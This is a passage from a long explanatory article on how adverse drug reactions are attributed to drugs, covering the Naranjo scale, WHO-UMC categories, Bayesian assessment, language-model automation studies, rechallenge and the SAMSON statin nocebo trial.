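13 − (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 8

That score of 8 is the highest in the "probable" range, and it requires full points on every remaining question, including the one about a previous reaction to a similar drug. A patient with no such history can score at most 7.

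In hospital studies, few reactions score as "definite" on the Naranjo scale. *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,676 reactions that pharmacists had scored at a children's hospital in Kansas City. The pharmacists answered "unknown" to the question about rechallenge in 88% of cases, drug level in 94%, dose change in 97% and placebo in 99%. Only 25 of the reactions, or 1.5%, were rated "definite". In Liverpool, Gallagher and colleagues found 12 "definite" ratings in 560 assessments. Some children had repeated bouts of fever with a low white-cell count during chemotherapy. Every investigator considered this a definite reaction, but its score on the scale was too low for that rating.

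The ceiling is a particular problem for the most dangerous reactions. *Assessing causality by means of the Naranjo scale in a paediatric patient* (Smeets, Eijk and colleagues, 2021) describes a 17-year-old whose lungs failed hours after his second dose of alemtuzumab, a drug that suppresses the immune system. His doctors could not carry out a dechallenge because the drug stays in the body so long, and a rechallenge was out of the question. The case scored 6, which counts as "probable". Smeets and colleagues caution against dismissing such a case because of that rating, since a severe reaction can rarely score higher.

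A case can get past the ceiling of 8 without a rechallenge in two ways, and both undermine the word "definite". The LiverTox instructions allow a "yes" to question 4 when the drug is well known to cause the reaction and a rechallenge would be unsafe or unethical. That adds two points for a rechallenge that nobody performed, and raises the ceiling to 10. A toxic drug level can also raise a score from 8 to 9. Yet under the written definition of "definite", which LiverTox prints beside the score, the event must have reappeared when the patient took the drug again.

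### Weights, gaps and sums

Gallagher and colleagues object that neither the 1981 paper nor any later work justified the weights or the boundaries between the bands. It is hard to see, for example, why an event that follows the drug should score as many points for its timing as for a positive rechallenge. Among the Kansas City children, 99.6% of the events came after the drug, so question 2 added two points to almost every total and did little to distinguish between cases.

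The exact weights may not matter very much. *Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm* (Murayama, Sakuma et al., 2018) studied 1,579 suspected reactions in Japanese hospital patients. A physician scored each one, and two reviewers then judged that 997 were real. A real reaction had about a 92% chance of scoring higher than a false alarm. Dropping questions 6 to 10, which nearly always scored zero, left that figure unchanged, as did keeping only questions 2 to 5 and giving each one point. The physician who did the scoring also took part in the final judgments, so the 92% is probably too high, but this affects the comparison between versions less.

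In that study, the scale's bands performed worse than its ranking. Reviewers accepted 94% of the events that scored 5 as reactions, but also 56% of those that scored 1. A cut-off of "probable" would have missed 39% of the events the reviewers accepted.

A more basic weakness is that the scale often fails to distinguish a missing answer from a "no". "Unknown" always scores zero, and "no" also scores zero on six of the ten questions. If the woman's lip had stayed swollen for months after she stopped spironolactone, that would have been evidence that the drug was not the cause, but question 3 would have scored zero, as if she had never stopped.

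Missing facts can therefore make a weak case look stronger. *RUCAM in Drug and Herb Induced Liver Injury* (2015) criticizes the scale because a patient reaches "possible" just by having taken the drug. This is correct, since an event that follows the drug scores two points, which is enough for "possible" even if everything else is unknown. A child in Kansas City whose answers to questions 1, 2, 3 and 10 were all "yes", the most common answer to each, would have 5 points and a "probable" reaction before anyone had looked for another cause.

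The scale also gives each answer the same points whatever the other answers are. The Portuguese girl gets one point for earlier reports, two for timing, none for dechallenge, two for rechallenge and one because doctors saw the rash. She loses one because her viral infection could have caused it. Her total is 5, or "probable", and without the rechallenge it would have been 3. But the rechallenge makes the virus a much less likely cause, and the scale still subtracts the full point for the infection.

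The opposite result is handled even less well. Suppose that a known reaction follows a drug, improves when the patient stops, has objective confirmation and has no apparent alternative cause, but doesn't return on rechallenge. The total is

1 + 2 + 1 − 1 + 2 + 1 = 6

The verdict is "probable", although the most informative test went against the drug.

### Overdoses, interactions and the liver

The 1981 definition of a reaction excluded poisoning, and overdoses show why the scale shouldn't be used for it. A patient who takes far too much of an opioid, almost stops breathing, has a toxic level in the blood and recovers minutes after the antidote would score 8 if other causes were excluded. Hardly any doctor would doubt that the opioid was responsible, but the toxic level adds only one point, and the two points for a reaction that recurs on re-exposure are out of reach because nobody will repeat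 the overdose.

The Naranjo questions assume a single suspect drug, so they handle drug interactions poorly. *Proposal for a New Tool to Evaluate Drug Interaction Cases* (Horn, Hansten and Chan, 2007) notes that several of the questions don't apply when two drugs act together. For example, a patient taking cisapride may develop an abnormal heart rhythm after starting a second drug that slows cisapride's breakdown. If her doctors stop only the second drug and the rhythm recovers, question 3 adds a point for that drug and nothing for cisapride, even though cisapride disturbed her heart. Naranjo and colleagues foresaw this and advised assessors to treat the interacting drugs together as the suspect, but the form has no place to record what each contributed.

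The Naranjo questions leave out details needed to diagnose drug-induced liver injury. According to LiverTox, these include how long after the first dose the injury began, how quickly the patient recovered, and which specific diseases the doctors ruled out. Drug levels rarely help, since most such injuries don't depend on reaching a toxic dose. LiverTox cites a Spanish study in which two reviewers scored 225 suspected cases. They agreed on 45% of cases using the Naranjo scale (kappa 0.17) and 72% using RUCAM, a scale made for liver injury (kappa 0.71).

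### The case for a crude scale

None of this shows that doctors would do better without the form. The raters in Toronto who agreed so poorly already had written definitions and experience, but they had no fixed list of things to check. The Japanese results suggest that most of the scale's benefit comes from that list, since the scale ranked events about as well with equal weights as with the original ones.

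Smeets and colleagues knew that their patient could not score high on the Naranjo scale, but they defend it because answering its questions required a systematic review. For question 5, which asks about alternative causes, they considered excess fluid, infection and bleeding from a low platelet count, and explained why they thought each was unlikely. A doctor relying on global introspection might have considered the same alternatives, but readers of the report could not have been sure of it.

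*A Bayesian Approach to Causality Assessment* (Lane, Hutchinson and colleagues, 1986), which Naranjo co-wrote, describes a more rigorous method. The assessor starts with the odds that the drug, rather than something else, would cause such an event in such a patient. For each finding, the assessor multiplies those odds by how much more likely the finding is if the drug caused the event than if something else did. A positive rechallenge can therefore count for much more in one case than in another, whereas the Naranjo algorithm always gives it the same number of points. But the assessor needs numbers for all of this, and for a reaction as rare as lip swelling on spironolactone, many of them would be guesses.

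The ten questions require far less information, but Naranjo and colleagues wrote that no algorithm can replace clinical experience in some complicated cases. They also thought the four categories overlapped and preferred to report the score itself. Publishing the ten answers, as Hosein and colleagues did, is even more useful. Anyone who thinks they scored the question about alternative causes too generously can subtract two points and see that the case becomes "possible". If they had written only that spironolactone was probably the cause, a skeptical reader could not have seen which answer was doubtful.

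## The WHO-UMC categories and the agreement between assessors

The Naranjo algorithm turns the answers to ten questions into a score. In the WHO-UMC system, the other widely used method, an assessor reads the report and places the case in one of six categories without scoring it. Each category has a short list of criteria, and the assessor decides how much each criterion counts, so the system is a form of global introspection. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) describes the system's guidelines as "intentionally non-explicit".

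### The six categories

Four of the categories form a scale. The table gives their criteria as Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024) list them in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*.

| Category | Timing | Disease or other drugs | Stopping the drug | Also |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Plausible response | The event is a specific, objective disorder or a recognized drug effect; satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary |
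| Probable (or likely) | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | Clinically reasonable response | No rechallenge needed |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear | |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable, but not impossible | Provide plausible explanations | | |

The remaining two categories are for reports that the assessor cannot place on this scale. The assessor temporarily labels a case "conditional" (or "unclassified") if they need more data for a proper assessment or are still examining additional data. A case is "unassessable" (or "unclassifiable") if the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can supplement or verify it.

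According to *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization*, the assessor first checks whether the event followed the drug within a reasonable time. If the timing makes a link improbable and something else explains the event, the case is "unlikely". If the timing is reasonable, the assessor considers whether disease or another drug could explain the event. If so, the case is "possible". If neither is a likely explanation, and the patient responded as expected to stopping the drug, the case is "probable".

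"Certain" is harder to reach, and assessors interpret it differently. It requires a rechallenge only "if necessary", which suggests that some events don't need one. Low blood sugar after an insulin injection might be an example, since insulin lowers blood sugar. But Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, always require a positive rechallenge for "certain". They found evidence of one in only 6,228 of the 1,484,350 reports in the FDA's database for 2024, or 0.4%.

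"Conditional" and "unassessable" let an assessor record that facts are missing without treating the gap as evidence about whether the drug caused the event. Under the Naranjo algorithm, a report with ten "unknown" answers is rated "doubtful", the same label given to an event with good evidence of another cause. Under the WHO-UMC criteria, "unlikely" requires evidence of both timing that makes a link to the drug improbable and a plausible alternative explanation.

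The separation is incomplete, because a case can be "possible" even when nobody knows what happened after the patient stopped the drug. Some "possible" cases therefore have a strong rival explanation, and others are just poorly documented. The criteria also leave gaps. An event with plausible timing, no apparent rival explanation and no information about stopping the drug does not quite fit either "probable" or "possible", and no category covers an event that the drug could not have caused.

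### Classifying the girl's rash

When the Portuguese girl returned to the hospital with her rash, the timing was reasonable for amoxicillin, but her mononucleosis could also explain the rash. Her case was "possible". Other facts would have changed the category:

| If the facts had been different | Category |
|---|---|
| A repeat test showed that she never had mononucleosis, and doctors found no other infection | Probable |
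| The rash first appeared two months after her last dose, during another viral illness | Unlikely |
| The laboratory had not yet returned her mononucleosis test | Conditional |
| The report said only "rash, amoxicillin", without dates, and nobody could trace the reporter | Unassessable |

Her doctors did obtain one new fact, the rechallenge, and it clearly moves her case to a higher category. The criteria don't settle whether that category is "probable" or "certain". One assessor might reason that the virus can't explain a rash that came back eleven weeks later, and choose "certain". A stricter assessor would choose "probable", because "certain" also requires a plausible response to stopping the drug, and her recovery is little evidence either way about the drug.

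### How often assessors and methods agree

A 2008 systematic review, which Mouton and colleagues cite, found 34 methods of causality assessment and sorted them into global introspection, algorithms and Bayesian methods. None has become the standard. In *A study of agreement between the Naranjo algorithm and WHO-UMC criteria* (Belhekar, Taur and Munshi, 2014), one rater classified 913 reactions at an Indian hospital by both methods. The table lists this result alongside studies in which several people used the same method.

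| Study | Raters | Cases | Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belhekar and colleagues | 1 | 913 | Naranjo against WHO-UMC | 0.14 |
| Gallagher and colleagues, first set | 7 | 40 | Between raters, Naranjo | 0.45 |
| | | | Between raters, Liverpool tool | 0.48 |
| Gallagher and colleagues, second set | 7 | 40 | Between raters, Naranjo | 0.44 |
| | | | Between raters, Liverpool tool | 0.60 |
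| Gallagher and colleagues, published cases | 7 | 37 | Between raters, Liverpool tool | 0.43 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 4 | 48 | Between raters, WHO-UMC | 0.61 |
| | | | Between raters, Liverpool tool | 0.27 |
| Ha and colleagues | 3 | 337 drug-event pairs | Between raters, WHO-UMC | 0.76 |

The studies calculate kappa in slightly different ways, so small differences mean little.

The two methods produced different verdicts in only 45 of the 913 cases (4.9%), but the kappa was just 0.14. It was low because nearly every case was rated "possible": 99.2% with the Naranjo algorithm and 93.9% with the WHO-UMC criteria. If the labels were assigned at random in those proportions, the methods would agree on about 93% of cases, so 95% agreement is barely better than chance. (The category totals imply at least 49 disagreements, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.) Kappa and the disagreement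 rate are hard to interpret separately, since an earlier comparison cited by Belhekar and colleagues found much more disagreement, 31%, but a higher kappa, 0.21.

Gallagher and colleagues designed the Liverpool tool because they thought the Naranjo scale underrated obvious reactions. They rewrote most of its questions, dropped the one about placebo, and arranged the rest in a flowchart that gives a rating without points. The seven investigators rated 80 hospital cases with both tools, and gave 12 "definite" ratings out of 560 with the Naranjo scale and 258 out of 560 with the new tool. The new tool's kappas were somewhat better, but its disagreements could be larger. In the first set, every pair of investigators using the new tool differed by two or more categories, such as "definite" and "possible", on at least 5% of cases, while most pairs never differed by that much with the Naranjo scale.

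The Liverpool tool produced less agreement in South Africa. For each of 48 cases, Mouton and colleagues randomly assigned two raters to use the WHO-UMC categories and the other two to use the Liverpool tool. The pairs agreed on 34 cases with the WHO-UMC categories and on 22 with the Liverpool tool. One likely reason is that the tool's flowchart skips questions. A rater who is unsure whether an underlying disease caused the event skips the question about rechallenge, even when the patient had a positive one. Raters did not reach that question in about half of the assessments.

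The comparison favored the WHO-UMC system because all four raters came from the same department and were used to global introspection but new to the Liverpool tool. Still, Mouton and colleagues cite two other studies in which assessors agreed about as well using global introspection as using the Naranjo algorithm. The large gain in agreement found in Toronto in 1981 may have depended on raters who knew the form and on published cases with unusually complete information.

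With every method, people disagree most when judging causes other than the drug. Raters using the Liverpool flowchart must judge how probable it is that an underlying disease caused the event. The two clinicians in South Africa had about five times higher odds of answering "low" than the two pharmacists. Naranjo's raters had differed in a similar way.

Discussion between assessors may improve agreement more than a different form would. The three experts Ha and colleagues recruited missed their target for agreement in a first trial run. After discussing their differences, they reached a kappa of 0.64 on new cases and later the 0.76 shown in the table.

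### Why agreement is not accuracy

Experts who discuss the criteria until they interpret them the same way will agree more often, but they may also make the same mistakes. Two assessors who rated every case "possible" would agree perfectly, but their ratings couldn't be used to distinguish the patients harmed by the drug from the others.

In three of the South African cases, both raters using the WHO-UMC categories chose "definite" (the study's term for "certain"), while both raters using the Liverpool tool chose "probable". One patient had blood in the urine while taking warfarin, another had liver injury on isoniazid, and a third had low blood sugar on insulin. No measure of agreement can show which pair of raters was right, because that depends on how likely each patient was to have been fine without the drug.

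Researchers usually deal with this by treating an expert consensus as the truth. Mouton and colleagues cite a study in which the Liverpool and Naranjo tools identified reactions equally well, as judged by such a consensus. But experts reach a consensus through global introspection, which the algorithms are supposed to improve on. Abuzgaia and Rieder tried a more independent check by comparing the same two tools with the results of laboratory tests and other investigations. Only 529 of the 924 patient charts at their Canadian clinic contained relevant findings, though, and patients whom doctors investigate thoroughly may differ from the rest.

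Mouton and colleagues regard a causality rating as expressing the rater's uncertainty about the evidence, and they note the criticism that methods designed for maximum agreement suppress useful disagreement. That criticism seems right for cases like the girl's. If one careful assessor says "certain" and another says "probable", a reader learns that the rating depends on how much weight to give her recovery after the drug was stopped, which a single agreed label would hide.

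### The Bayesian alternative

The Bayesian method that Naranjo helped to develop expresses this uncertainty as a probability. The starting odds are called prior odds, and the assessor multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each finding, which is how much more likely the finding is if the drug caused the event than if something else did:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × likelihood ratio …

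We can reuse the estimate that 6.5 of every 29.5 rashes among mononucleosis patients treated with amoxicillin would not have occurred without the drug. This makes the girl's prior odds 6.5 to 23, or about 0.28.

The likelihood ratios below are guesses for the sake of the example. Suppose that a rash on that day was 1.5 times as likely if the drug caused it as if the virus did. Suppose also that 60% of patients whose rash amoxicillin caused would react to it again. The figure is well below 100% because some of these rashes need the virus as well. Finally, suppose that 3% of the other patients would happen to develop a rash during the test. The likelihood ratio for a positive rechallenge is then 0.60 / 0.03, or 20, and the posterior odds are

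(6.5 / 23) × 1.5 × 20 ≈ 8.5

Odds of 8.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 89%. Without the rechallenge, the odds would have been 0.42 to 1 and the probability 30%. If she had taken the drug again and not reacted, the probability would have fallen to about 15%.

The prior matters a great deal until the rechallenge. Using the highest of the other published rash rates would raise the probability that the drug was the cause, before the rechallenge, from 30% to 96%. The WHO-UMC category would be "possible" in both cases, because the virus could also explain the rash. The positive rechallenge raises the 30% to 89% and the 96% to more than 99%, so the choice of study then hardly matters.

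The method can also compare several causes at once. *A Bayesian generating function approach to adverse drug reaction screening* gives the example of a patient with abnormally low blood pressure who takes one drug for blood pressure and another to control the heart rate in atrial fibrillation. Either drug or the heart condition could be the cause. An assessor could give each possible cause a probability, and evidence for one would count against the others. But many elderly patients take a dozen drugs, and each drug would need its own prior and likelihoods.

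This burden is the main reason few assessors use the method. *Evaluation of inter-rater agreement between three causality assessment methods used in pharmacovigilance* (2016) says that Bayesian methods have "greater credence" but lower acceptance, because they require complex calculations. A computer can do the arithmetic, and researchers have developed a tool called the Bayesian Adverse Reaction Diagnostic Instrument, but finding the numbers to enter is harder. Even for a common antibiotic and a common infection, the published rates give very different priors, and assessors can easily mistake a precise answer for a reliable one.

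### Automating the assessment

The FDA's database received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011. The rater in India needed about 4 minutes per case with the WHO-UMC categories and 10 with the Naranjo algorithm. At 4 minutes each, two million reports would occupy nearly 70 full-time raters for a year. Several groups have therefore tested whether language models can do the assessments.

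Models do well when they only have to pick out the most suspicious drug. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 50 reports that each listed 2 to 11 drugs. In the 45 cases that the experts could judge, versions of ChatGPT and Gemini named a drug that the experts also suspected 87% to 92% of the time. Pharmacy students did so in 87% of cases, and the suspect named in the original report matched in 78%. The task was made easier by the 28 cases that had at least two acceptable answers.

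Grading the causal link is harder. Ha and colleagues had four models apply the WHO-UMC categories to the 337 drug-event pairs their experts had rated. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.64 with the experts' majority verdict. It recognized most "unlikely", "probable" and "certain" cases but only 28% of those the experts called "possible". Its answers across five runs agreed with a kappa of 0.92, higher than the agreement between the experts, so its mistakes must have been consistent too. The model dates from mid-2025, so newer ones may do better.

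A model can also go wrong by filling in missing facts. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's Naranjo scores with experts' scores for 723 reports. In 99% of cases, the experts gave no points on whether the event followed the drug, because the treatment dates were missing. The model often inferred the order from context and gave two points. This was one reason the final categories matched in only 45% of cases.

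Heckmann and colleagues then raised the match to 72% by adjusting temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. No temperature worked better across all cases, so they chose one for each case, guided by how closely the model's answers resembled the experts'. The improvement is probably of little practical use, because an assessor with a new report has no expert answers to compare with.

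An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026), raises a different doubt about the human benchmark. The best of three small medical models matched the experts' final category in 64% of 150 reports. The two experts agreed on every question in every report, using both the Naranjo and WHO-UMC methods. No other group of human raters described here came close to that. The reports may have contained so little information that most answers were obvious, or the experts may not have worked entirely independently.

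The system that most closely matched experts on Naranjo categories used four AI agents and a human junior assessor, who read the agents' output and assigned the points. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) describe it in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*. One agent searched the literature, one checked the drug's label, one decided whether the event was objectively observable, and one weighed the clinical evidence. The categories matched the expert reference in 79% of 1,562 drug-event pairs, with a kappa of 0.59. On the question about alternative causes, the answers matched in 85% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.27.

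A junior assessor, apparently the same person, had also written the first draft of the expert reference, which probably made the two sets of scores more alike. Lopez and colleagues also tested whether the system did better when shown similar cases that experts had already scored. In 60 drug-event pairs, agreement on alternative causes rose from 65% to 83%. But they chose pairs on which the system had at first disagreed with the experts about at least one of three questions, so some improvement was likely on any second attempt.

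## Stopping the drug and giving it again: dechallenge, rechallenge and the statin trial

A grade can be no better than the facts in the report, whether a doctor or a language model assigns it. Some of the most useful facts come from stopping the drug (dechallenge) and giving it again (rechallenge). If the event subsides and then returns, most assessors become fairly confident that the drug caused it. But in a British trial of statins, which are widely used cholesterol-lowering drugs, patients showed this pattern even though their symptoms mostly did not come from the drug.

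### What each result shows

Suppose a patient's rash clears up within days of stopping a drug, which is a positive dechallenge. If she had the rash for a year while taking the drug, the recovery is hard to explain unless the drug was causing the rash. If she had a viral rash that normally lasts a week, she would probably have recovered anyway.

Patients also often stop several things at once. *Correlation versus Causation?* examines 226 reports of liver problems in people taking the painkiller flupirtine. In 59 of them, the reporter gave no information about other drugs. At least 32 of those 59 patients improved after stopping flupirtine. But they had probably been taking other painkillers too, and may have improved because they stopped all of them.

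If the event continues after the patient stops the drug (a negative dechallenge), something else may be sustaining it, but the drug could still be the cause. Some drugs can do permanent harm, such as the antibiotic gentamicin, which can destroy sensory cells in the inner ear, and the patient's hearing does not come back when treatment ends. Other drugs stay in the body for a long time, as alemtuzumab did in the teenager whose lungs failed.

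Stopping a drug can also cause symptoms. A patient who stops an antidepressant because it seems to make her anxious may stay anxious because of withdrawal, and wrongly conclude that the drug never caused her anxiety. According to *Reporting patterns of adverse drug withdrawal events using individual case safety reports*, 24,295 reports of withdrawal reactions in the FDA's database involved a hospital stay.

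A positive rechallenge is stronger evidence than a positive dechallenge, because an unrelated illness would have to return by coincidence after the patient restarted the drug. Such coincidences do happen, so researchers sometimes check for other causes. In *Rechallenge after anti-tuberculosis drug-induced liver injury in a high HIV prevalence cohort*, a rechallenge counted as positive if a blood marker of liver injury doubled after the patient restarted a tuberculosis drug. A panel of specialists then considered whether anything other than the drugs could explain the rise.

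Sometimes a different event appears when the drug is restarted. *The Role of the Lymphocyte Transformation Test in Immune-Related Adverse Events* describes eight cancer patients who restarted checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that make the immune system attack tumors more aggressively. All eight had another immune reaction, but some whose first reaction had been mild now had joint pain instead. On a strict definition, the joint pain cases were negative rechallenges because the original event did not return, but they suggest the drug was still provoking the immune system.

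An ordinary negative rechallenge, in which nothing happens, is evidence against the drug, but it can mislead too. The second dose may be smaller, or an infection that contributed the first time may have passed. The patient's body may also have adapted to the drug, which is called tolerance. For example, opioids often cause nausea that fades within days of continued use, and a patient who then skips a dose and resumes may not feel sick again.

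*Drug induced pancreatitis*, a review of case reports, found eight patients who took the suspected drug again without another attack. Other case reports had implicated seven of the eight drugs. Those reports make it more plausible that the drugs can cause pancreatitis, but they don't show that the drugs caused it in these patients. Two of the eight cases were still rated "probable" on a standard scale.

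### Stopping a drug or blocking its effect

The Naranjo question about dechallenge covers two different experiments, stopping the drug and giving a specific antagonist (a second drug that blocks the action of the first). In *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients*, the answer was "yes" for 22 of 52 suspected reactions in an Ethiopian hospital, but a "yes" could mean either experiment.

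Instead of withdrawing a drug, a doctor can sometimes give an antagonist, which stops the drug from working while it is still in the body. Naloxone, for example, displaces opioids from the receptors they act on. If a patient who is barely breathing wakes up within minutes of receiving it, an opioid was almost certainly responsible, because few other conditions respond to naloxone or pass so quickly. This can be better evidence than recovery after withdrawal, which may take hours or days, long enough for the patient to have recovered naturally. However, it does not show which opioid the patient took, and her breathing may fail again if the naloxone wears off before the opioid does.

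We learn less about the cause of a reaction when the treatment is less specific. Antihistamines relieve itching from many causes, so a patient who improves on them could have reacted to a drug, a food or an infection. Even a perfect antagonist suppresses the effect without removing its source, and an added instruction may do the same to a model's unwanted behavior.

### When rechallenge is unethical

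Rechallenge risks repeating the harm, so whether doctors can justify it depends on how bad the event was and how much the patient needs the drug. *Correlation versus Causation?* would allow it only when the patient needs the drug for a serious disease and has no alternative. Rechallenge with a painkiller that may have injured the liver does not meet that standard.

In most of the flupirtine rechallenges, patients resumed the drug without medical supervision. The injury returned or got worse in 13 of the 14 cases with a known outcome. The true rate is probably lower, because a patient who restarts a drug without trouble has little reason to report it.

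Checkpoint inhibitors can meet the standard, since the cancer may be fatal without them, but restarting them is dangerous. Four of the eight patients who restarted them had a severe reaction. One patient who had originally developed severe lung inflammation did so again 17 days after restarting the drug, and 5 days after restarting it a second time.

Muscle aches on statins are much better suited to rechallenge. They are unpleasant but rarely dangerous, and many patients who stop would benefit from a drug that prevents heart attacks and strokes.

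### The SAMSON trial

*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin, Placebo, and No Treatment* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of intolerable symptoms, most often muscle ache. The symptoms had to have begun within two weeks of starting the drug. Forty-seven of the participants had tried at least two statins. The trial excluded anyone who had suffered a dangerous side effect, such as rhabdomyolysis (severe muscle breakdown).

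Each participant received twelve bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four contained atorvastatin (20 mg a day), four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Neither the participants nor the staff who dealt with them knew which tablets were atorvastatin. Every day the participants rated their symptoms in a phone app, from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable). They could stop taking a month's tablets if the symptoms became intolerable, and start again with the next bottle. When someone stopped early, the main analysis used estimates of the scores they would have reported for the rest of the month had they continued, so that stopping would not make the tablets look milder. Forty-nine participants completed the year.

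| | No tablets | Placebo | Statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average symptom score | 8.0 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.7 to 11.3 | 12.1 to 18.7 | 13.0 to 19.6 |
| Months of tablets stopped early | – | 38 of 221 (17.2%) | 46 of 213 (21.6%) |
| Score more than halved within three days of stopping | – | 60% of occasions | 50% of occasions |

Symptoms were clearly worse with either tablet than with none, but the difference between statin and placebo was small enough to be due to chance (P = 0.39). This is a nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect a treatment to harm them. The symptoms are real, and 23 of the 60 participants had to stop taking the placebo early in at least one month.

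Howard and colleagues summarized the result as a nocebo ratio:

(placebo − no tablets) / (statin − no tablets)

The denominator is the total increase in symptoms when people take statin tablets, and the numerator is the increase that occurs even when the tablets contain no statin. The rounded scores in the table give

(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 / 8.3 ≈ 0.89

and the published figure is 0.90. So about 90% of the extra symptoms on statin tablets also occurred on placebo. This is a share of the average symptom score, and it does not mean that the statin had no effect on nine patients in ten. The same ratio could arise if the statin slightly worsened everyone's symptoms, or if it badly affected a few people and left the rest alone.

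The original plan was to calculate a ratio for each participant and then average the ratios. This failed because some participants felt no worse on statins than on no tablets. Someone who scores 10 without tablets, 15 on placebo and 10.5 on the statin has a ratio of 5 / 0.5, or 10. If the statin score were 9.5 instead, the ratio would be −10. The average ratio was 2.2, with a confidence interval of −62.3 to 66.7, which is too wide to be useful. An independent statistician advised pooling the scores before calculating the ratio.

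Researchers who change their main outcome partway through a trial deserve some suspicion, and Howard, Wood and Francis (2022) admit to "statistical oversights" in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* But the conclusion doesn't depend on the ratio, because the three average scores show that placebo accounted for most of the increase.

### What unblinded stopping and restarting would have shown

If the same people had stopped and restarted their statins without any placebo, almost any assessor would have blamed the statin for their symptoms. Their average symptom score would have been about 8 off the drug and 16 on it, a difference far too large to be chance. The symptoms would often have eased within three days of stopping and returned on restarting, up to four times in a year.

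The assessor would have been right in one sense, because these people would have had fewer symptoms without the tablets. But they would have had nearly as many on identical tablets containing no statin. A causal claim about a drug requires comparing it with a placebo, and ordinary rechallenge only compares taking the drug with not taking it. Repeating the rechallenge does not help, because the patient's expectations return each time they take the drug. The Naranjo form includes a question about placebo, but a patient who reacted to both would lose one point for the placebo reaction and keep two for the positive rechallenge.

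Real patients get less reliable evidence than this imaginary experiment would give, because they stop the drug when their symptoms are at their worst and restart it when they feel well, instead of following a schedule. Symptoms that vary at random will usually improve after a bad spell and worsen after a good one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A patient can therefore find a convincing link between the drug and the symptoms even if neither the statin nor the act of taking a tablet has any effect.

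Participants' daily symptom records differed widely. Participant 10 had intense symptoms all year, with or without tablets. Participant 53 had almost none, despite having abandoned two statins before the trial. Participant 45 felt worse when taking tablets, but about equally so on statin and placebo. According to Howard and colleagues, participant 43 may have had a true reaction to the drug. Participant 40 had marked symptoms in both statin months but left before trying a placebo month, so we can't tell what caused them.

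Doctors disagree about whether the timing of symptoms helps to identify a true reaction to a statin. MSD Manuals' *Statins and muscle symptoms* (2021) advises that it does, including how soon a patient improves after stopping. The trial suggests that it doesn't, at least for symptoms that begin within two weeks. Neither how much symptoms increased when participants started a month of tablets nor how much they eased when participants stopped helped to predict whether the tablets contained a statin. But MSD Manuals is surely right that doctors shouldn't dismiss the symptoms, which may have another cause that needs treatment.

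Participants saw their own results, and six months after the trial 30 of the 60 were taking statins again, including 10 who had stopped tablets early during the trial because of side effects.

### Objections and other blinded trials

Healio's *Nocebo effect may explain many cases of statin intolerance* (2020) quotes two objections from the cardiologist Francine Welty. She says the result applies only to symptoms that begin within two weeks, whereas 85% to 90% of patients with muscle pain in an earlier trial, SEARCH, developed it after the first month. She also objects that the trial had no washout period to let one treatment wear off before the next began. Symptoms from a statin month could have carried over into a placebo month. The European Atherosclerosis Society's *Commentary SAMSON SAMS and nocebo effects* also raises the lack of a washout period.

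Carryover can't easily explain why placebo months were worse than months without tablets. The order of the months was random, so lingering effects of the statin should have raised the scores in both by about the same amount. But those effects could have made the nocebo ratio too high. If they added one point to both the placebo and no-tablet averages, the statin's full effect would be 9.3 points instead of 8.3, and the true ratio would be 7.4 / 9.3, or about 0.80.

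Another objection, from a comment on the medical site PracticeUpdate, is that the trial did not first confirm that its participants reacted to statins and not to placebo, so it cannot show that all statin muscle pain is spurious. This is correct, but such a check would have excluded the people the trial set out to study, whose only evidence of intolerance came from tablets they knew to be statins. The comment also notes that 49 people is a small number, and a small trial could easily miss a few true reactions.

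*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial, StatinWISE, which avoided some of these problems. The trial recruited 200 people who had stopped statins, or were thinking of stopping, because of muscle symptoms. Each was to have three periods of atorvastatin and three of placebo, in random order. The periods lasted two months and participants rated their symptoms only in the last week of each, which left more time for earlier effects to wear off and for slower reactions to appear. Symptom scores, from 0 to 10, averaged 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on placebo. The estimated difference was −0.11 (confidence interval −0.36 to 0.14).

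StatinWISE had no months without tablets, so it can't separate a nocebo effect from aches that people would have had anyway. It also lost many participants, and only 151 contributed to the main analysis. Among the 113 who finished and received their results, 17 had scored at least one point higher on the statin. Herrett and colleagues told these 17 that the drug might be contributing to their symptoms. Some may have had true reactions, but with only three periods of each treatment, others would have a difference this large by chance.

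In GAUSS-3, another blinded trial in people who had reported muscle symptoms on statins, 26.5% had symptoms on placebo but not on the statin. If an unblinded test of the statin had coincided with those symptoms, they would have been wrongly attributed to the drug. But Howard and colleagues report that by day 28, about 22% of participants had stopped the statin and 15% the placebo, so the drug may have caused some of the symptoms.

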